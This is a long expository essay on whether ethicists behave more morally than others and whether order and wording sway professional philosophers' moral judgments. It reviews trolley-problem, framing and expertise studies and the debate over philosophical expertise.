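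If ethicists rely on reflection more than instinct, we would expect them to behave better than other people where instinct is a poor guide and worse where it is a good one. For example, if instinct is a poor guide to what we owe animals and distant strangers but a good guide to manners, we would expect ethicists to eat less meat, give more to charity, and be ruder. The evidence that they eat less meat and give more is mixed. There is hardly any evidence that they are ruder, since they were about as courteous as their colleagues over email and at conferences.

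The explanation also requires the training to offset the original deficit almost exactly, which would be a coincidence. The classroom experiments do not rule out this explanation, because they tested ordinary students rather than future ethicists. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure students' conduct before some chose ethics, then follow them for years.

### Scheler's signpost

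Some ethicists may keep their work and their lives separate on principle. The German philosopher Max Scheler wrote inspiring books on ethics and religion in the early twentieth century, but he lost the right to teach because of predatory affairs with students. According to a story repeated in *Does It Matter If Ethicists Walk the Walk?* (Schwitzgebel, 2023), Scheler told a distressed admirer who asked about the discrepancy that "the sign that points to Boston doesn't have to go there."

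Schwitzgebel finds the answer disappointing but makes the best case for it that he can. A university pays an ethicist to assess arguments, as it pays a chemist to do chemistry, and it would be unfair to demand exemplary conduct only of the ethicist. An ethicist may also have good reason to distrust her own conclusions. Someone who argues in journals that having children is wrong may do well to go on being a loving mother. Finally, a philosopher who must live by his conclusions has a motive to avoid demanding ones. He is a poor judge of whether he should give away his children's college fund if he would have to act on his answer.

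The idea that ethicists keep moral reflection separate from how they live fits the American ethicists' strict views and ordinary conduct. But if most ethicists kept the two fully separate, their opinions about eating meat would be unrelated to what they eat, and they are not. German-speaking ethicists were also sometimes more lenient than their colleagues, which would be surprising if separation had freed them to reach demanding conclusions.

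One reply to Scheler's remark, taken as a justification, is that a teacher's conduct is evidence about the teaching. Jim Skidmore, one of Schwitzgebel's readers, suggested that extreme misconduct shows that the author does not believe what he wrote. Conduct can also show what a doctrine means, as when a reader of "All men are created equal" learns that Thomas Jefferson owned slaves. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *One Reason to Walk the Walk*, adds that people who try to live by a principle have to decide what it requires in hundreds of awkward cases. A man who says "don't deceive your spouse" after sixty years of happy marriage has learned what counts as deception, whereas Kant, who never married, had not. Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers* raises the related worry that a philosopher who has never lived by a principle may lack evidence about whether it is plausible.

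How much an ethicist's conduct matters to a student depends on what the student relies on. Gibson (2026), in *The Problem of the Ethical Ethicist*, compares a badly behaved ethicist to a doctor who smokes while telling a patient to quit. The patient may resent the advice, but it is still correct, and medical research confirms it independently of the doctor. A student who accepts a moral claim on a teacher's word has no comparable check and should care whether the teacher believes it. But a student who has followed Singer's argument about eating animals can examine its premises regardless of what Singer eats.

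Whether people act on their beliefs is also a poor measure of what they have learned. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *On Holding Ethicists to Higher Moral Standards* (2015) describes a hypothetical ethicist, logician and businessman who take a course on the ethics of meat. All three change their diets, but a year later they are eating meat again. The logician and the businessman no longer think it is wrong, but the ethicist still does. Only the ethicist is acting against his beliefs, but if eating meat is wrong, he is also the only one who is right about it.

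### Why meat might be different

If German-speaking ethicists did eat less meat than other professors, as they reported, reflection may have changed their conduct. Some of the explanations can easily accommodate this, because ethicists work on the topic of meat and common opinion about it may be wrong. The conjecture about mediocrity needs an extra assumption, such as that German-speaking ethicists have more vegetarian friends. But charity is just as familiar a topic in ethics, and the German-speaking ethicists did not stand out there. An explanation that covers only meat therefore needs a reason why meat is different.

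In 2020, Andrew Sneddon, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, assessed twelve psychological hypotheses on this question, eleven of his own and one from the researchers who ran the German-language survey. He judged three plausible as a starting point. He did not address why the pattern appears among German speakers but apparently not among English speakers, and noted that language and culture matter less the more the two groups share training and a profession.

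One of the three factors is generic emotional support, the idea that feelings help a moral conclusion motivate action. Someone persuaded that factory farming is wrong may already pity animals, while few people have any comparable feeling about unpaid conference fees. Another factor is cost, since seeing an action as expensive can arouse feelings that discourage people from taking it. For example, a professor would find it painful to think about giving up a tenth of her salary, whereas a bean stew costs her very little.

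The remaining hypothesis is social categorization, the sorting of people into kinds. Vegetarians are a recognized kind of person, with their own restaurants, cookbooks and friends, so someone who becomes one has a reason to keep avoiding meat. People who answer their email have no comparable category to belong to. Social categorization might also help explain why many students pledged to avoid meat in some class sections and few did in others.

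Sneddon offered these as hypotheses to test, and their predictions differ. If the sacrifice involved is the main obstacle, ethicists should also do better on other duties that they believe in and that require little sacrifice. But American ethicists held stricter views on organ donation and were no more likely to be donors.

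## How order and wording sway philosophers' moral judgments

Ethicists who behave much like their colleagues might still be better judges of moral questions. One test is whether irrelevant factors, such as the order in which cases are presented, sway their verdicts less than other people's. Philosophers often treat verdicts on imagined cases as evidence for or against a moral theory, so verdicts that shift with such factors would also weaken their arguments.

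### Three kinds of case, read in two orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied the order. Some pairs were trolley problems, such as Switch and Push. Others concerned moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves. In one such pair, a drunk driver hits a tree and another, who drove just as badly, hits a girl. The remaining pairs contrasted doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one.

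The table shows how many people gave Switch and Push the same moral rating.

| Rated Switch and Push alike (2012) | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialty or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Nobody answered the same pair in both orders, so the study could not show whether order changed any particular person's answer. But if the people who read Switch first were otherwise like those who read Push first, about a quarter of the ethicists would have answered differently if they had read the cases in the other order. Because the study included only 91 of these ethicists, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. The cases about moral luck and about doing and allowing harm also produced order effects of about the same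 size in philosophers as in other people.

Order mainly changes judgments about Switch. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch too, but most people who have just approved of flipping the switch don't approve of pushing, and conclude that the cases differ. *Order effects in moral judgment*, a paper by other researchers also published in 2012, finds the same pattern in earlier experiments. According to the paper, order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when an act they normally reject comes just before.

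Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that order effects come partly from a wish to be consistent, which philosophers are trained to have. A person who wants to treat like cases alike will carry her verdict on the first case over to the second, so her judgments depend on which case she sees first. This may be why philosophical training gives so little protection against order effects.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka has wondered whether the order of cases influenced the trolley literature. Philosophers widely accept turning the trolley in "looping" cases, where the sidetrack rejoins the main line and the one person's body stops the trolley. Otsuka suggested that they might have rejected this if they had first seen a looping case alongside one like Push. When he presented the cases to undergraduates in that order, most of those willing to give an opinion said that killing the one person was impermissible.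 In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

### From cases to principles

Order also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed. At the end of the questionnaire, after reading all the cases, participants answered an abstract question about harm as a means and harm as a side effect, which showed whether they endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect. The philosophers differed only in the order in which they had read the cases, yet 62 percent of those who had read Switch before Push endorsed the Doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first, as Schwitzgebel explains in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012).

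The gap was much wider when the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction. Of the philosophers who read both pairs in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70 percent endorsed the Doctrine, compared with 28 percent of those who read both in the order that encourages people to see the cases as equivalent. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. The Doctrine is one of the best-known principles in moral philosophy, so most of these people must have thought about it before.

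Non-philosophers' answers about the Doctrine did not depend on the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect the abstract question with the trolley cases they had read much earlier. Order also affected philosophers' opinions on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about acts and omissions, while for non-philosophers it was the other way round.

Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced many philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose principles to justify those verdicts. Jeremy Pierce, a reader of his blog, objected that this treats an ordinary way of doing ethics as a fallacy, since people often start with judgments about cases and look for the principles behind them. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may well be true. But if a philosopher's support for it depends on something she would not accept as a reason, such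 as the order of two stories, then her verdicts did not come from a settled commitment to the principle.

Both points seem right. A philosopher who infers the Doctrine from her verdicts on Switch and Push may be reasoning well from a bad starting point rather than making excuses, so "rationalization" may be too harsh a word. But the inference is still a problem for her, because she would presumably cite the Doctrine as an independent reason to think that the two cases differ.

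Another reader, Sam Rickless, pointed out that principles other than the Doctrine could separate Switch from Push. For example, one could say that flipping the switch only redirects an existing threat, whereas pushing the man does him a new harm. Schwitzgebel thought this made the result more surprising, because philosophers who rated the cases differently could have appealed to such a principle, or to physical contact, without changing their opinion of the Doctrine.

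### A study that gave philosophers every chance

For their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They recruited academics from departments they had not approached before, and compared 497 philosophers with 921 academics who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They used famous cases so that anyone who recognized the first could guess what came next.

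They also randomly assigned half the participants to a reflection condition and told them to consider arguments for and against their first inclination, and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. After each case, these participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before the question appeared, with the text still on the screen. The other half received no special instructions.

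Everyone read Switch and either Push or Drop, and rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2, on the good side of neutral, when people read it first and 4.2, on the bad side, when they read it second. Ratings of the other cases changed less and in the opposite direction. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, and Drop averaged 4.8 and 4.3. Since even Push's ratings changed a little, the rule that order affects only normally acceptable acts is not exactly right.

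| Rated the pair alike (2015) | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

People were more willing to treat Drop and Switch alike than to treat Push and Switch alike, presumably because Drop involves no physical contact. But the order of the cases affected judgments about both pairs to a similar degree.

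For the 99 ethics specialists, the difference was 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 12 to 48. Schwitzgebel and Cushman don't conclude that specializing in ethics makes people's judgments less steady. The contrast with other philosophers was not quite statistically significant, and it was one of eleven such comparisons, so one or two striking results were likely by chance.

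They found no significant difference between the order effects in philosophers and in other academics, though on this measure the effect was smaller among philosophers. The table's figures imply that the share who rated their pair alike rose by 14 points among all philosophers, from about 39 to 53 percent, and by about 27 points among the other academics. If the groups were equally susceptible, a difference this large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. It might therefore be due to chance, but the study does not rule out that philosophers were much less affected by order.

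Taken together, the studies give little reason to think that philosophers resist order effects better than other academics do, though they could have missed a modest advantage. The average ratings, which are a finer measure, showed no detectable difference in how far the two groups moved. In 2012, philosophers shifted slightly more than other academics, by 19 points compared with 16.

Participants in the reflection condition took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49, and fewer of them rated the two cases alike (39 percent, compared with 54). They apparently thought harder and became more inclined to see a moral difference, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

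The experiment shows that a brief pause and a reminder to consider alternatives don't remove the effect, which is discouraging for people who hope to reduce bias with such advice. It is weaker evidence about conclusions that philosophers reach slowly and in discussion with others. Someone writing a paper on the trolley problem may spend months on it rather than a minute and a half, rereading the cases in every order and hearing objections from colleagues.

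### "Saved" or "die"

The same participants then answered the disease problem, in which Program A is safe and Program B is a gamble, and a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown. Each participant read one problem with the outcomes described as people saved and the other with the same kind of outcomes described as people who would die.

On the first problem they read, 32 percent of philosophers chose the risky program when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79 percent did when they were described in terms of deaths. For other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. The wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 points and other academics' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking people to think about "different ways of describing the case" did not reduce the effect.

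This is the largest effect in either study, and it is hard to attribute to poor reasoning in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer. They also cite a study in which intelligence analysts, who assess risks for a living, were more susceptible than college students to wording of this kind.

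If David Mandel is right that readers take the numbers as minimums, it may be rational to choose differently depending on the wording. Program A would look better than its stated average when the description counts lives saved, and worse when it counts deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman have two replies. First, the wording was the same whether a problem came first or second, so on Mandel's account it should have had the same effect both times, but it did not. The odds they report imply that on the second problem roughly 60 percent of participants chose the risky program under either wording. People seem to have compromised between the new description and the choice they had just made. Second, participants who knew the example well should have understood that the numbers were meant to be exact, yet the wording swayed them as much as it swayed the others.

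The first reply is not conclusive, because reading two such similar problems in a row might alert people that the numbers are exact, which would give them a reason to answer the second one differently. But this defense implies that they misread the first problem. The second reply also counts against it, because 62 percent of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects of this kind.

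A broader version of Mandel's idea may still be right. In their review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information. A colleague who describes a program by the lives it will save is often recommending it, and it is reasonable for a listener to take that into account. In the experiment, the wording was assigned at random and so carried no recommendation, but participants may have responded to it as they would in conversation.

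### Familiarity, expertise and stable opinions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants what they knew, since averages across all philosophers could hide differences among the real experts. Among the philosophers, 77 percent said they were familiar with both trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 20 percent claimed expertise on them, and 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. Fewer claimed expertise (13 percent) or a stable opinion (26 percent) on framing effects. A third knew about earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems.

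Order and the saved-or-die wording affected philosophers who claimed familiarity, expertise or a stable opinion at least as much as they affected other philosophers. These comparisons involve smaller groups than the comparison with other academics, so they could have missed a moderate benefit. But the effects were mostly larger among the philosophers who made these claims.

The result for stable opinions is the most awkward for philosophers, because it suggests that people can't tell whether their own verdicts are steady. However, the scale measured how good or bad an act is, not whether it is permissible. A philosopher's considered opinion that one may flip the switch could stay the same for twenty years, even if she rated the act 3 on one occasion and 4 on another.

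The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. They say only that they have not found the level of expertise, if there is one, that protects against order effects.

### The Doctrine a second time

The 2012 finding about principles did not recur in 2015. This time, 59 percent of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 62 percent of those who had read it second. In the 2012 finding, endorsement was 16 points higher among those who had read Switch first. The interval around the 2015 difference includes a lead for that group of at most about 6 points, so an effect of the original size is very unlikely under the new conditions.

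Those conditions were different, though. The philosophers had just answered the questions about diseases and meltdowns, half of them had been told to reflect, and the questionnaire left out the moral luck cases, which had helped to produce the widest gap in 2012. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original and did not already know the research. Of these, 22 of the 40 who read Switch first (55 percent) and 14 of the 26 who read it second (54 percent) supported the Doctrine. With so few people, a shift of 16 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

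The cases may also have influenced principles in other ways. Participants were asked whether harming someone face-to-face is better or worse than harming someone less directly. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32 percent called personal harm *better*, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. Perhaps imagining the shove made personal harm harder to excuse. The other academics showed no such difference, but they were more likely to endorse the Doctrine after reading Push (60 percent) than after reading Drop (50 percent), although the Doctrine treats those cases identically. The difference among philosophers was smaller (63 and 57 percent) and could have been due to chance.

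Order affected philosophers' verdicts in two sizable samples, but the evidence that it affected their views of the Doctrine comes only from the first. The claim that order influences philosophers' verdicts is therefore better supported than the claim that they adjust their principles to fit verdicts they reached for bad reasons.

### Five biases and a shark

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, then both at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, tested a wider range of influences. In a large online experiment that they preregistered and published in 2022, they compared laypeople with ethicists. To count as an ethicist, a participant needed at least a master's degree in philosophy and a specialty or competence in ethics. As Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, explain, they took five biases from research on decision-making and built a moral case around each:

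- **Focus.** The question mentions either the people an act would save or the person it would kill.
- **Prospect.** The description of a risky choice counts either lives saved or deaths, as in the disease problem.
- **Accounting.** People treat equal costs differently depending on how they group them in their minds.
- **Perspective.** The person who acts is either "you" or somebody else.
- **Decoy.** An extra, inferior option makes one of the others look better.

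In the Focus case, a man named Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can attract it by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming between him and the shark. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise. For some, the statement ended by mentioning that the five would be saved, and for others, that the fisherman would be killed. Both groups had read the whole story, so neither ending added any information.

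Each participant read all five cases either in versions expected to raise agreement or in versions expected to lower it. Across the five cases combined, the versions significantly affected agreement among both ethicists and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for ethicists, but that difference could be due to chance.

In separate tests of the five biases, only the Prospect wording significantly affected ethicists. Both that wording and the question's focus in the shark case significantly affected laypeople. On a more lenient statistical test, ethicists showed three of the five biases and laypeople showed four. Horvath and Wiegmann think ethicists have an advantage in the shark case, but see little reassurance for philosophers in it, because nobody could have predicted which biases ethicists would resist.

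The advantage may not be real. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, because one result may fall just above the threshold and the other just below it. The difference itself has to be tested. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure the smaller effects among ethicists were for Focus and Prospect, Wiegmann replied that the analysis had not corrected for testing several biases at once. With that correction, the result for Prospect would remain significant but the one for Focus would not. Wiegmann still expected the advantage on Focus to appear again in a new study, partly because other work had found the bias in laypeople.

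The disease wording clearly swayed ethicists, but this exchange suggests that it swayed them less than laypeople. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage, and Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance or some difference in the materials or participants explained the discrepancy. The choice of comparison group may explain it. Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other holders of graduate degrees. If advanced education of any kind makes people somewhat less susceptible to these effects, ethicists could do better than the public even if their training in ethics didn't help.

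Some readers doubted that the shark case involves a bias. One suggested that mentioning the fisherman's death might make people imagine that Carl intends to kill him. Horvath answered that nothing in the story suggests this, so laypeople who read it that way would be misunderstanding the case, and ethicists would still be better at understanding it. But that would be a skill at reading stories rather than at weighing what matters morally.

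Resistance to one influence may not carry over to another. Ethicists might learn to ignore the last words of a question and still respond to how a gamble is described. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model, which became less sensitive to the order of options after further training but more accepting of its users' framing.

### Extra options

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in the 1990s that people would stop objecting to pushing the heavy man if the story gave them more choices. An early test on laypeople, *When killing the heavy man seems right*, found no significant effect with Unger's own materials but did find one with adapted versions. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, also tested ethicists. Participants read a version in which they could only push the man or do nothing, and another that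 added four intermediate options.

The extra options made people rate pushing more favorably, and ethicists were no less susceptible than laypeople. Horvath (2022) reports in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that the difference between those who saw the two-option version first and those who saw the six-option version first was clear among ethicists but not statistically significant among laypeople. As with the shark, that contrast alone doesn't prove that ethicists are more susceptible.

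The ratings for pushing the man went up when other options were listed, and it is difficult to see why merely adding choices should make pushing more acceptable compared with doing nothing. Additional options can be morally relevant, but a better alternative is a reason to rate pushing lower. If one option would save everybody, for instance, pushing would become much harder to justify.

Philosophers have done somewhat better on at least one famous case. Robert Nozick asked whether we would enter a machine that gave us a lifetime of blissful but unreal experiences. In a 2019 study that Horvath describes, philosophers answered different versions of this question more consistently than laypeople did, though 29 percent of the philosophers still gave inconsistent answers.

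### Personality and free will

Personality can also influence philosophical judgments, apart from how a questionnaire is designed. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) studied extraversion, a partly inherited tendency to be outgoing. More extraverted people, and especially warmer ones, are more likely to be compatibilists, who think that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if earlier events completely determine what they do. The researchers measured expertise with a validated test of knowledge about the free will debate instead of relying on people's own claims. The link with extraversion persisted among those with expert knowledge.

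The link between extraversion and compatibilist intuitions is modest. Feltz and Cokely (2019) combined a decade of research in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* and found the link strongest in cases about emotionally charged acts such as murder, with an effect size of about 0.22. If we read this as a correlation, extraversion accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in those judgments. In unemotional cases the effect was 0.09 and could have been zero.

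Researchers can randomly assign people to read Push first, but they can't assign them to be outgoing, so something that goes along with extraversion may explain the difference in judgments. Warm people, for example, may pay more attention to features of a case that really do bear on responsibility. Still, if two equally well-informed philosophers disagree about free will because one is friendlier, at least one of them is wrong, and further study of the debate doesn't seem to fix this.

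### "You" or "Jim"

In a case by Bernard Williams, a traveler in South America comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if the traveler will shoot one. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers whether the traveler was morally obliged to accept. In one version the traveler was "you", and in the other he was a man called Jim.

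Among undergraduates, 19 percent said they themselves would be obliged to shoot, and 53 percent said Jim would be. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 percent saying this of themselves and 9 percent of Jim. A second experiment asked 49 philosophers whether flipping the switch was permissible in a version of Switch. Of those who imagined doing it themselves, 89 percent said yes, compared with 64 percent of those who read about a bystander named John. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, had found the reverse among undergraduates, with 65 percent saying yes for themselves and 90 percent for someone else.

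Under most moral theories, you and Jim have the same duties in the same situation. Tobia and colleagues considered the reply that philosophers might see a relevant difference between "Jim" and "you" because they believe they have better motives or sounder judgment than ordinary people. They answered that this belief would justify different judgments only if it were true, and that the evidence on ethicists' conduct gives little reason to think it is. They also acknowledged that their sample included philosophers of every kind, so the results provided little evidence about ethicists in particular.

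A more basic problem is that the effect may not exist. Only about 25 philosophers read each version of Switch, so two or three different answers could have removed the result. In 2018 Cova and colleagues tested how well findings in experimental philosophy replicate. They repeated Nadelhoffer and Feltz's study of undergraduates and did not find the effect. Horvath and Wiegmann then found no effect of perspective in either ethicists or laypeople, and their experiment was large enough that they think there is probably no effect.

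A 2013 report that the smell of the disinfectant Lysol altered philosophers' moral judgments deserves even less weight. Horvath notes that other researchers have generally failed to reproduce the results of such experiments.

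## Whether biased judgments disprove philosophical expertise

Philosophers who rely on case judgments can reply that most experiments on bias tested the wrong people. We do not distrust mathematicians because the public has poor intuitions about infinite sets, as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig has pointed out, and philosophers also have years of training that the public lacks. As an argument, the expertise defense has two premises and a conclusion:

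1. Training gives philosophers expertise in judging cases.
2. This expertise protects their judgments from irrelevant factors.
3. So findings about how such factors sway untrained people do not carry over to philosophers.

The experiments on philosophers count against the second premise, at least for the cases tested. Defenders can answer that those experiments were poor tests of expertise, or that philosophers can be experts without this protection. Critics also doubt the first premise, because it is hard to see how anyone could learn to judge moral cases well.

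### Learning without feedback

*Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander, 2010) considers several ways in which training might improve philosophers' intuitions, including practice with hypothetical cases, and finds no good reason to think any of them works. The argument draws on research finding that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players do better than novices, while clinical psychiatrists, financial advisers and long-term political forecasters generally do not. In the successful fields, trainees see a great many cases and quickly find out whether they were right.

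The philosopher Steve Clarke, who developed the argument further, gives the example of a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The nurse soon finds out whether the hunch was right, and this improves the next one. A student who judges that it is wrong to push the hiker never gets this kind of feedback. Her teacher may disagree, but the teacher never got such feedback either. Clarke concludes that philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions.

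Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, replies that the research covers the wrong kinds of task. Nearly all of it concerns predicting events, intervening in them, or sorting things into categories defined by others. Prompt feedback is valuable for these tasks because success depends on how the world responds. Bach thinks philosophers mostly try to build general theories, which succeed by being coherent, simple and able to unify different subjects. A philosopher can find a contradiction in a theory without this kind of feedback.

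Bach also questions how badly the experts who supposedly perform poorly actually do. Many of the studies compared them with statistical formulas rather than with novices. In Pennsylvania, for example, a formula using three facts about a prisoner predicted reoffending better than a four-step review by parole officials. But experts can do worse than a formula and still do better than novices, as one study of stock pickers found. And someone with knowledge of the subject had to choose the facts for the formula.

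Finally, Bach argues that experts can acquire some skills without direct feedback. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. The doctors knew what to look for but were bad at combining what they saw into an overall judgment. Philosophers might similarly be good at noticing which features of a case matter.

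This reply weakens Clarke's conclusion, since a lack of feedback gives us no reason to expect accurate intuitions but doesn't show that they are inaccurate. It does less to support the first premise. Judging that pushing the hiker is impermissible looks more like sorting an act into an existing category than building a theory, and Bach allows that the feedback argument may be strongest for applied fields such as applied ethics. The example of the doctors is also less encouraging than it seems, because researchers could tell that the doctors had picked out the right features only by knowing how long each patient had lived, and ethics has no comparable records.

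Ethics students do get prompt feedback on their reasoning. If a student claims that the Doctrine of the Double Effect condemns Push but permits Drop, a teacher can show her within a minute that it treats them alike. The feedback argument therefore casts much more doubt on whether ethicists reach true verdicts than on whether they are good at working out what a principle implies.

### Asking philosophers about cases they already know

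In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that the experiments gave philosophers a different task from everyone else. A layperson who reads about the runaway boxcar has to form an opinion, while a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for ten years can report the one she already has. Her answer shouldn't depend on which case comes first, even if the order did affect her when she met the cases as a student. So the order effects are puzzling whether or not philosophers are experts, and Rini thinks we need to explain them before drawing conclusions from them.

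Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have known the cases, so they were not experts in the relevant sense. Some may have answered too hastily to recognize them, much as Rini once stepped around a woman in a coffee shop before realizing that the woman was a friend. Others may have had no settled opinion to report. In a large survey that let philosophers give qualified answers about the trolley problem, only 48 percent plainly accepted or rejected switching. Finally, participants may have had opinions that changed from one occasion to the next.

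Rini argues that only the last explanation threatens the expertise defense, and only if the philosophers didn't know their opinions were unstable. Philosophers who know they waver about a case can avoid resting a theory on it. She appeals to John Rawls's idea of a "considered judgment", which is confident, stable and attentive to the facts of the case. Some evidence suggests that people can tell which of their judgments are stable. In a 2010 study of non-philosophers by Jennifer Cole Wright, order had less effect on the judgments people felt confident about.

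Rini was writing about the first experiments. *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, a draft of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 paper, cites her argument and tests several of her explanations. Unfamiliarity, haste and the lack of a settled opinion seem unlikely to explain the results, because the effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases, had to pause before answering, or said they had a stable opinion.

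The philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion come closest to the people Rini has in mind. On the trolley cases, 12 of the 34 (35 percent) who read Switch first rated the pair alike, compared with 19 of the 39 (49 percent) who read it second. This 14-point shift is about the same as the 16-point shift among the remaining philosophers. But with so few people, the true shift could be anything from 35 points in the same direction to 9 points in the opposite direction.

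The result for wording is clearer. Among philosophers who claimed expertise and a stable opinion on framing effects, 24 of 28 (86 percent) chose the risky program when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 8 of 19 (42 percent) when they were described as people saved. The low end of the interval for this difference is 18 percentage points. However, a person can have a stable opinion about framing effects without having decided which program to choose.

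These results answer most of Rini's objection, but participants said only whether their opinion on the whole topic was stable, not how confident they were in each rating, and nobody answered the same questions twice. Rini proposes questioning the same philosophers twice, some time apart, asking how confident they are in each answer, and letting them say that they have no settled view. If confident answers still changed, the philosophers could not reply that they had known they were wavering.

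Relying on considered judgments also has a drawback. In 1951 Rawls required them to concern fairly easy cases that are likely to arise in ordinary life, and he excluded hypothetical cases, though he later dropped that exclusion. A philosopher who accepts his original conditions can defend her judgments about debts and promises, but has to give up the trolley cases as evidence, and with them much of the literature on killing and letting die.

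Rini also notes that philosophers might have intuitions no better than anyone else's, yet make better use of them by discarding the doubtful ones and checking the rest against each other. The experiments on verdicts don't test this. The best evidence against it was the 2012 finding that the order of cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed, but that effect did not recur in 2015. So philosophers may use their intuitions well, although nobody has shown that they do.

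### How many errors an order effect implies

We can calculate the minimum number of errors an order effect must involve without knowing which verdict is right. The ethics specialists in the 2015 study rated their pair of cases alike 26 percent of the time when Switch came first and 56 percent of the time when it came second. Suppose one answer, either "alike" or "different", is correct in both orders.

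If the two groups of ethicists were otherwise similar, at least 30 in every 100 would have answered differently in the other order. Each of these 30 is right in one order and wrong in the other, whichever answer is correct. If half of them see each order, 15 will be wrong, so order alone accounts for at least 15 errors per 100 judgments.

The total number of errors is higher, because some people would give the wrong answer in either order.

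| Correct answer | Wrong when Switch is first | Wrong when Switch is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two acts are morally alike | 74% | 44% | 59% |
| The two acts are morally different | 26% | 56% | 41% |

So at least 41 of every 100 judgments were wrong. If the acts are different, there were 41 errors, 15 due to order and 26 from people who would have rated the acts alike in either order. If the acts are alike, there were 59 errors, 15 due to order and 44 from people who would have rated the acts differently in either order. Disagreement among the ethicists therefore implies more error than the order effect does.

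The figure of 15 errors per 100 could be too high or too low. The interval around the 30-point difference runs from about 12 to 48 points, which corresponds to 6 to 24 errors per 100. Among philosophers as a whole, the shift was about 14 points, or 7 errors per 100. But the figure could be higher if some people respond to order in the opposite way from most. If 36 ethicists in 100 moved toward "alike" and 6 moved away from it, the difference would still be 30 points, but 42 people would have changed their answers and order would cause 21 errors.

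The calculation also assumes there is a correct answer. Someone who thinks moral judgments are neither true nor false can reject the word "error" but still faces part of the problem. In the discussion of Horvath and Wiegmann's study, a reader suggested that intuitions only reveal our own commitments. Joachim Horvath replied that biases would then often keep us from seeing what those commitments are. An ethicist who would call the acts alike when they are presented in one order and different when they are presented in the other has not found out what she thinks about them.

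### Whether the effects are too small to matter

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects, including order effects, make moral intuitions unreliable. If so, nobody is justified in trusting a moral intuition without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, objects that the reliability of intuitions depends on how large the effects are. We have good reason to trust our eyesight even though it is sometimes mistaken.

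She measures an effect by the share of people who would have given a different answer under the other presentation. In one experiment she cites, Nick lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read about a stranger first and a friend last, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. The 22-point difference means that about 22 percent of people would have answered differently in the other order, and 78 percent would have answered the same.

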